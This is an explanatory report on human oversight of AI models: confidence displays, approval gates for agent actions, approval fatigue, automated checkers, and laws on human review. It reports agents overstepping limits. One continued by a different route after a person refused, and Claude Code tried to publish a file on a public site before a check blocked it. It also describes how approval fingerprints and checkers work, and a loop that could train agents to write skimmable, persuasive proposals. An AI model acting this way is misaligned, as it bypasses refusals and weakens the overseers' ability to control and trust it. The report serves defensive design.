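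In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence brought people's estimates closer to the answers' actual accuracy.

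These results encouraged the idea that more detail about a model's doubts would help further. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this on 192 Americans, most of them graduates and none with a medical job. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI model, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could open the links in its answer or search the web before they decided. They saw one of four versions:

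- no confidence information;
- one score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar;
- a diagram of the argument, with a score for the main claim and for each point for or against it;
- the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but had no significant effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones. With the diagram, people checked less: they opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The single score did not significantly change agreement or checking, but both it and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers.

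None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without one and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. The differences could be due to chance. Accepting every answer would have given 50% accuracy.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people did less checking of their own because they treated the diagram as a check in itself. Checking also had limited value on such hard questions. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident still got only half the questions right. The displays differed in layout and scoring method as well as detail, so detail alone may not explain the results. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated to match what current systems would show.

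Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of accurate warnings. Their 210 British participants read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI model which puzzle pieces to place on a board. Participants said whether they would accept each of the model's moves, in most versions without seeing the board. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
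|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on some of the moves that the researchers knew were wrong | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model itself was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

A plain description of what the AI had done cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. Accurately placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by a further 21 points, but deployers can't place hedges that way because they would have to know which answers are wrong.

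When the model's own uncertainty determined which moves were hedged, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so this was hardly better than placing the hedges at random. The hedges still influenced readers, who accepted 49% of the correct moves that had a misplaced hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description.

Fluent explanations can make an answer look more certain than it is. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, written explanations of a program's forecasts of household electricity use. The explanations raised the models' stated confidence but did not improve their accuracy in any of five tasks. Text without useful content also raised their confidence. When a forecast rested on abnormal data, the explanations seemed to make the models worse at noticing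 that it was unreliable.

Because the readers were models, the experiment provides little evidence about clerks. It is relevant if the retailer has a second model check the assistant's recommendations, since that model might do better without seeing the assistant's reasons. For people, Lukassen and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of people and AI.

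### Asking a question instead

An assistant that is unsure which kettle broke can tell the customer so, or it can ask which one it was. Asking seems better for the customer, who only has to answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do afterwards.

Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, with a list of requirements for each. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and chose an option based on their answers. For the other half, it chose between the same options at random. One of its three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each violated one. For example, one lock would arrive in two weeks when it had to be installed within a week.

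| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations fitted people's wishes better. Preference-based requests for changes fell from 19% of cases to 11%. But acceptance of faulty recommendations rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones, so people were no better at telling the two apart.

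The questions also seemed to make people less careful about the subjects they covered. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who has just said she'll install the lock herself, and sees a lock she can install, may not check the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues did not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a recommendation that fits.

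No group in the experiment saw the assistant state its doubt, so the results can't show that a question works better than a hedge. The argument for asking applies when the customer has the missing fact. She knows which kettle broke, and her answer settles the doubt before the retailer decides anything. A message such as "We may have the wrong order" would leave her to work out what to do. A question doesn't help with doubts she can't settle, such as what a photograph shows.

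Models are poor at choosing when to ask for clarification. In the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that three models asked for it on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions when they saw the pieces as images. Vague instructions made the models less sure. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed their stated uncertainty, because they often chose the wrong lookalike with nearly the same confidence. Two similar kettles could have the same effect on the refund assistant. The retailer should therefore use code to make the assistant ask which item the customer means whenever the order record contains two that match the complaint.

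After she answers, the software should check the dates and the amount again. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system run extra checks on the parts it has asked about, because people look less closely at those. The researchers have not tested this.

### Does showing confidence help?

Supporters of confidence displays argue that people can use them to decide when to rely on the system. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Sceptics reply that displays mostly raise or lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. The arbitrary labels in the 5,151-person experiment had this effect. Warren and colleagues also cite Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), who found that highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more right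 ones.

Which side is right depends on where the warnings fall. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that carry a warning, *R* the share of right answers that carry one, and *d* the drop in acceptance that a warning causes. Acceptance of wrong answers then falls by *d* × *W*, acceptance of right answers falls by *d* × *R*, and the gap between them widens by

*d* × (*W* − *R*)

If warnings are equally common on wrong and right answers (*W* = *R*), the gap does not change, and the sceptics are right. In that case, a more striking design raises *d*, but the gap can change only if the system gets better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

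If the retailer puts a warning on the 100 claims with a confidence of 80% or less, it flags 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 80 of the 950 right ones. *W* is 40% and *R* is about 8%, which is much better than the puzzle model's results. Suppose a clerk normally confirms every recommendation, and a warning lowers acceptance by 25 points, roughly the drop that accurate hedges caused for wrong moves in the puzzle experiment. The clerk would then reject five wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. Even a fairly good warning does more harm than good if people respond by rejecting the recommendation, because right recommendations are much more common than wrong ones.

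If the clerk responds to the same 100 warnings by checking, she has a chance to find 20 mistakes, but only if she can work out the right answer. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. The retailer's photograph claims present a similar problem, since clerks judge them only slightly better than the assistant does.

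The evidence on the scores that language models produce today favours the sceptics. People in the puzzle experiment responded strongly to accurate hedges, and none of the evidence shows that people ignore good warnings, but they responded just as strongly to bad hedges. A deployer should therefore measure *W* and *R* on its own cases before it shows users any confidence estimates.

### Giving each level an action

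If readers disagree about what a confidence score means, showing them an instruction works better than showing them the number. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents. The retailer can also attach a task to each confidence level.

The screen could show clerks how often the assistant has been right on similar claims instead of its stated confidence. When the assistant reports 95% confidence, the screen might read, "Right on 92 of 100 claims like this. Compare the order number with the customer's message, then decide." When it reports 60% or 80%, the screen might read, "Wrong on 1 in 5 claims like this. Open the photograph and the order record and decide from those." Each message gives the clerk a check they can do in the time available. The check should also depend on why the assistant is unsure, so a claim with two possible orders needs a different instruction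 from one with a blurred photograph.

Customers need a different message, because they can't do much with a success rate. Suppose a customer bought a white kettle on 2 March and a steel one on 28 March, and writes on 20 April that her kettle has stopped heating. The assistant picks the white kettle and refuses the claim. A typical message might be:

> We have refused your refund request. Our system is 85% confident in this decision. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

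The customer can't tell what the 85% measures, and the message contains no information to check. If she trusts the retailer, she may give up a refund she is owed. The retailer could send this instead:

> We have refused a refund of €40 for the white kettle you bought on 2 March. Our terms allow 30 days, and you wrote to us on 20 April, 49 days later. If you meant a different order, or if a date is wrong, you can choose "Something is wrong" and a clerk will look at your claim. If the details are right, you don't need to do anything.

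The new message has no confidence figure. Like the descriptions in the puzzle experiment, it shows what the system did in a way the reader can check against what she already knows. She knows the steel kettle is the one that broke, and she bought it only 23 days before she wrote. She needs to act only if the details are wrong, and the message gives her one thing to do in that case.

Better still, the rule in code would prevent a refusal for the wrong kettle. The order record contains two kettles, so the assistant would have to ask first, "You bought a white kettle on 2 March and a steel one on 28 March. Which one stopped heating?"

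Some refusals depend on a judgement that the customer can't verify, such as whether water damage came from misuse. In its message, the retailer can still describe what it saw in the photograph and invite her to explain what happened.

None of these experiments tested a display that names an action, so the retailer should test its own. It could give volunteers invented refusals, some of them wrong, along with the facts a real customer would know. Half would read the old message and half the new one. The retailer would count the wrong refusals and the right refusals that each group contested. If the new message raises both numbers by the same amount, it has made people more suspicious without helping them find mistakes.

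## Asking people to approve an agent's actions

A customer can contest a refusal after reading the letter, but the retailer will rarely get back €900 that it paid into the wrong account. The retailer therefore makes the assistant ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse. An approval is a person's permission for one action or plan that an agent has proposed. A clerk who approves a payment decides whether it may be sent now, which is different from reviewing a claim by examining the case and a recommendation.

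### How an approval works

Suppose the assistant proposes to refund €300 for a coffee machine.

1. The assistant names a tool and its arguments: the payment service, €300, the order number and the card the customer paid with.
2. Ordinary code finds that the amount is above €200, saves the state of the work and pauses.
3. A clerk sees a description of the proposed payment.
4. The clerk approves or rejects it.
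5. The code checks that the payment about to run is the one the clerk approved, and sends it.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an agent along these lines that turns analysts' questions into database queries and dashboards (*A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*). At each turn, the AI model can request one tool, ask a question or finish. Only the surrounding software can record an approval. The software saves its state to a file, so a run can resume after a long wait or a restart.

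The clerk's decision at step three depends heavily on what the prompt shows. Many approval prompts show a technical command rather than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and lists 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

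A better prompt states the effect: "Refund €300 to the card used for order 2031, a coffee machine delivered on 3 March. We can rarely get this money back." Code should write this text from the payment's arguments and the order record. If the assistant writes it, a mistake in its understanding of the claim will also appear in the description, and the clerk will have nothing to check it against.

### One approval for one action

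If the software recorded only that a clerk had approved a refund, the assistant could change the amount or the account afterwards and still issue the refund. Wu, Tang and colleagues prevent this by storing a code with each approval. Their software puts the tool's name and arguments in a standard form and runs them through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing even one character produces a different code. The software computes the code again just before the action runs and blocks the action if the codes differ. It deletes the approval after one use, whether or not the action succeeded.

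The software also ignores any argument that looks like a confirmation, so the model cannot approve its own request by adding "confirmed: yes". In one test, the agent's first query failed because it contained an invalid name. The agent corrected the query, and a person had to approve the new version before it could run.

A fingerprint of the arguments does not cover everything that determines an action's effect. If a clerk approves "run the month-end script" and a colleague edits the script an hour later, the arguments still match the fingerprint. Wu, Tang and colleagues solve a similar problem for finished dashboards. Before anyone can preview a dashboard, the software tests it against live data and stores a fingerprint of the file that passed. Regenerating the file cancels the test result. The retailer could include the current state of the order record in its fingerprint, so that an approval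 lapses if another clerk refunds the order first.

Exact matching also leads to more approval requests. In another test, the agent kept rebuilding a dashboard that already worked, and each rebuild cancelled the last successful check. A person approved three of these checks before the run hit its 30-step limit without finishing.

### When a step fails

Wu, Tang and colleagues' agent stops if the approval check breaks or the software cannot save its state. It continues if it cannot write to its audit log, on the reasoning that a logging fault should not block a permitted action. That seems reasonable for reading a database, but a retailer would probably prefer the agent to stop, since it would otherwise send money without recording why.

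Retries need care because an action that returned an error may still have happened. The dashboard agent makes up to three attempts to look up table descriptions if a connection fails, but it never automatically repeats a real query. If the bank does not respond to a €300 payment, the retailer's software should first check with the bank whether the money left, and ask the clerk about a second attempt only if it did not.

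Wu, Tang and colleagues simulated ten faults, including changed arguments, a duplicate call and a failure to save state. The system handled all ten as intended, and no unapproved action affected an outside system. The tests covered only faults the team anticipated and do not show that the design would withstand an attacker. The researcher who evaluated the system had also developed it.

A rejection is harder to enforce than an approval. Agents look for another way when something blocks them, which is useful when a file is missing but harmful when a person has said no. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on by a different route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

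Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company, although the obstacle was a technical fault. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the company's coding agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

At the retailer, an assistant whose €300 payment is rejected might offer a €300 voucher instead. The voucher would have a different fingerprint, so the software would treat it as a new action and request approval again, or skip approval if vouchers don't need it. The software should therefore record the rejection against the claim and block any other compensation for it until a clerk reopens the claim.

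### Approval as a separate service

The retailer may also have an agent that orders stock and another that manages advertising. If each has its own approval code, a manager who lowers the limit from €200 to €150 has to change it in three places and may miss one. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes one approval service for all of an organisation's agents.

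An agent sends the service its proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approving it. The service works out whether a person needs to decide. If so, it finds someone with the right role, sends the request by email, chat or another channel, and waits. The agent either checks back at intervals or gives the service an address for the answer. With every decision in one place, the organisation can apply the same thresholds everywhere and see how people respond to different agents. Cheng and Cheng present a design and argue for these benefits, but they report no measurements.

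In their design, the agent carries out the action itself after it gets the answer, so it could act without making the call or after misreading the answer. The retailer's payment service, which already checks the amount, should therefore also require an approval with a matching fingerprint for any payment above €200.

### Approval fatigue

All of this ensures that the clerk approved exactly the action that ran, but not that the clerk thought about it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests.

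The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, the company's figure was 97%. When Claude Code instead presented a plan for a piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time.

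Like the acceptance rate in the planning trial, the 97% does not show whether people read the requests, since most may be harmless. The comparison with plans is also loose, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design. The comparison shows that people still object when they disagree with something substantial, but not that reading plans helps them catch dangerous actions.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

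Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits, and an action such as deleting a database may leave no trace in the code.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% reported often approving actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjustment for how long and how often they had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven action types. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour and cannot show causes, but it gives little support to the idea that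 warning clerks about risks would make them more careful.

These findings also matter for interpreting an organisation's approval records. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the agent may be able to take them without approval. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may instead reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving.

### The 1,053-tester study

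To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

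Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated checker, called auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether each action may proceed. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checker stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the checker alone stopped 800 and the person alone stopped six, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Checker stopped it | Checker let it through | Total |
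|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person who answers every prompt as these testers did therefore raises the share by about half a percentage point, but every prompt interrupts that person.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. If their catches had been independent of the checker's, they would have stopped 13.6%, or about 16. These commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

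This is a strong argument against asking people to confirm every command as a backup to a checker. It does not show that people are useless at approvals, because the testers answered every prompt, and someone who saw only a few doubtful ones a week might read them properly. The study also counted only clearly dangerous commands, but a user may stop a safe action that is not what they asked for, and a clerk may know that a permitted refund is not owed. About one in ten of the dangerous commands, 110 in all, got past both the testers and the checker. Where a single mistake could destroy a company's records, a clerk and a checker are not enough, and it is better not to give the agent the ability to destroy them.

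Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in the session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. If those who clicked fastest got through the most prompts, part of the drop may be due to differences between the testers.

The initial 17% may matter more than the drop to 5%. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so tiredness cannot be the main reason. They may not have read the command, may not have understood it, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Showing fewer prompts could bring the figure back to 17%, but raising it further would require other changes.

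Anthropic had a reason to want this result. It published the study in the post announcing auto mode as the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, where it also notes that the mode lets its models work alone for longer. The testers were also not risking their own work, and developers may look harder at a command that could delete theirs. Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the checker would have blocked in the study. Without that false-alarm rate, the 89% is hard to judge, since a checker that blocked everything would score 100%.

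Anthropic's figures from real sessions support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, and some probably keep manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The sample also included only flagged sessions, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary use.

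Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on) themselves. If people stop one dangerous command in seven, users will need to review these changes differently from how the testers did. Their review might work if the requests are rare, concern a system the reviewer knows, and come with a clear explanation of what the change would do.

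### Giving the agent less to ask about

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to have fewer requests. If the assistant cannot pay into a new account, no clerk has to approve such a payment. The tiers in the refund table already let it look up orders without approval. For coding agents, the usual method is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can work without reaching anything outside it. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability.

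Developers seem to want limits like these. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, developers said in more than half of the responses that they wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible, as well as reliable.

Another way to reduce approval requests is to let users set permissions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the person had asked for.

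One group approved or denied every action. A second group approved or denied only the actions that a model didn't let through. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
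| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Requests for out-of-scope actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision until the agent was about to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group. The approval rate was high partly because stricter people had chosen "never" and did not see the requests. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the rules also blocked less overall than asking people to approve every action.

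Yan's groups had only 34 to 44 people each, and some participants joined the rules group after random assignment had ended. The difference between the rules group and the group that approved everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules group and the model group did not. Still, the result suggests that an organisation should write the standing rules itself and make them decisive. If a retailer asked each clerk to choose between "allow", "ask" and "never", clerks would probably choose "ask" often.

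Answering fewer requests did not make people stricter either. The second group answered 10 requests instead of 18 and approved a slightly higher share of the out-of-scope ones. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this is weak evidence about how a clerk would handle the fiftieth request.

Yan's participants blocked about 60% of bad actions when they saw every request, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and the actions were easy to understand, such as buying a lounge pass. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants quickly had reason to be suspicious, whereas the testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. No experiment has tested these causes separately. A clerk's requests would be as readable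 as Yan's, but nearly all of them would be legitimate, as they were for the testers.

### Approving plans and batches

One decision can also cover many actions. The agent can present a plan for approval before the work, or present everything it did as a batch afterwards.

A plan can help a person catch the mistakes that most often make developers step in. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A misunderstanding is much easier to see in a plan than in a single command. At the retailer, if only one kettle had broken, "refund both kettles" would stand out in a plan, but a prompt to approve the second €40 payment would look normal.

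But approving a plan does not ensure that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. To hold the agent to its plan, the software has to turn the plan into limits, such as these three orders, these accounts and at most €300 in total. It can then allow every action within those limits and ask the clerk about anything else. The clerk makes one decision instead of three, and that decision covers only what was in the plan.

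Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all its changes together. Related changes are easier to judge side by side. For example, the three €190 refunds on one order would stand out in a list. Batches suit reversible actions, like edits to a document. For refunds, the assistant would have to prepare the payments and hold them until a clerk releases the batch.

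Large batches bring back the original problem. In the survey, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files. A clerk who has to release 50 refunds with one click might read only the first five. The retailer could list unusual payments first and require a separate decision on each.

Showing people exactly what will change may also help. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of code changes, less often approved four types of sensitive action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but the difference may instead arise because careful people are more likely to read diffs.

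### Automated checking with escalation

In Claude Code's auto mode, the checking model looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve individual actions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several subscription plans, so many people who don't write code will use it.

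In Yan's experiment, the model in the second group sent all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Even a checker that finds every problem is therefore only as strict as the person it asks for approval. The checker in Anthropic's study blocked 89% of commands, but fewer will stay blocked if users can approve them anyway.

For each type of flagged action, the deployer should decide whether the checker requests approval or blocks the action. Auto mode blocks sending code or secrets outside the company, so users who want to do so have to leave the mode or run the command themselves. Other limits apply in every mode. Users can write rules that block a tool entirely, and Claude Code will not automatically approve certain deletions of critical directories unless the user has switched off that protection. The retailer could have its checker block any payment to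 an account on the fraud team's list, and send a clerk only the claims where judgement could change the decision.

When the checker requests approval, it should give the reason. A clerk who sees "This customer has claimed nine times this month" knows what to look at and can tell the request apart from a routine one.

Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks is harder to assess. It brings in a person when the agent is doing something suspicious, but that person has been watching less closely than before and has to work out what the agent has been trying to do. Mitchell and colleagues consider this the central problem.

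### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues summarised their position in August 2026 as "Oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983. She observed that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the machine's current state, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they are needed.

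Agents make this worse, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because users must judge a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and messages while doing their own work. So they take shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that code is correct because it passed a few tests. With less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, they get worse at both. Newcomers may never learn enough to catch mistakes.

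The paper also describes a feedback loop that could make the agents themselves harder to oversee. Developers often train models on people's reactions and measure deployed agents by how often users approve or complain. If a tired user approves a proposal because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards proposals that read well. The agent learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it when developers optimise for approval and users approve proposals without checking them.

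Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this with research on automation and on the use of AI systems, but they present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits their account of fatigue. The study covers single sessions, so it does not show whether people lose skill over months.

They answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The distinction from search engines is fair, but the reply does not show that people will fail to adapt, since experience could teach them which requests deserve attention.

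Mitchell and colleagues propose several improvements to tools, and they partly agree with those who argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But a tired person does not read explanations carefully, and a wrong explanation can make them more trusting. Better tools also do not shorten a shift or put someone with the right knowledge in the role.

The remaining objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once training makes AI systems do what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Training on people's preferences also depends on people whose judgement may be suffering from the same effects, and who tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This is a strong reply to the idea that preference training is enough, but a weaker one to the use of a checker like auto mode, which could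 make mistakes and still do better than testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Anthropic mainly over what to do about inattentive approvals. Anthropic moves most approvals to a model, while Mitchell and colleagues want to protect human attention and accept automation only for checks that need no judgement. Their remedies include limits on what an agent may do without approval, enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, regular practice without AI, planted errors, and asking for a person's own view before showing the agent's. They also propose that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it, and that employers should drop output targets that reward quick approval. They do not test how well these measures work together, and they acknowledge that people may dislike systems that slow them down and that monitoring reviewers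 is a form of workplace surveillance.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. The tester data are a good reason to stop asking people about every command, and a clerk with 50 real decisions a day can give each one more attention than a clerk with thousands of routine prompts. But taking people out of routine approvals makes Bainbridge's problem worse, because the clerks who handle the exceptions get less practice on ordinary claims. A retailer that uses a checker should therefore have its clerks decide some refunds from start to finish.

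The feedback loop is easier to prevent than the loss of skill. The retailer should not train the assistant on clerks' approvals, or report its approval rate as its accuracy. The retailer can instead use later evidence, such as successful complaints, or claims decided by a second clerk who had not seen the first answer. Generating the approval prompt with code also helps, because training then cannot teach the assistant to make the prompt more persuasive.

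## Human review of decisions about individuals

A clerk who reviews a case, rather than approving an action, needs to know something about the person involved. Suppose the retailer also lets customers pay by instalments, and the assistant recommends whom to accept. A wrong refusal would deny someone credit, and several legal systems set conditions on the clerk's role in the decision. Employers, benefit offices and insurers face similar conditions.

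### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may use such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

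The restriction covers only fully automated decisions, but the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA Holding* judgment of December 2023 limits an organisation's ability to avoid it by having an employee sign each one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

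After *SCHUFA*, a clerk's signature on an instalment refusal does not settle whether Article 22 applies. The court gave no acceptance rate or review time at which reliance becomes too strong, so the retailer cannot calculate in advance whether it complies. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but the EU's legislators were still negotiating them in summer 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

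The EU AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of high-risk systems. The category includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, but not ordinary refund claims. Article 14, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
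- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. A company could give a trained clerk 1,000 cases a day and a button to override the system, and argue that it had met most of the wording.

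These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending law of July 2026 (EUR-Lex), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

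The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

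The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Employers often seem to fall short of this. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO studied more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

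California has the most specific definition of human involvement. Its privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as loans, jobs and healthcare. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Another firm, Kegler Brown, points out that if the reviewer fails any of these tests, the decision counts as made without human involvement. The business must then give the person a notice and other rights.

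During rulemaking, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide. Under the final version, companies can keep their software outside the definition by having people genuinely review the decisions. The rules gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply.

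### Cigna's bulk denials

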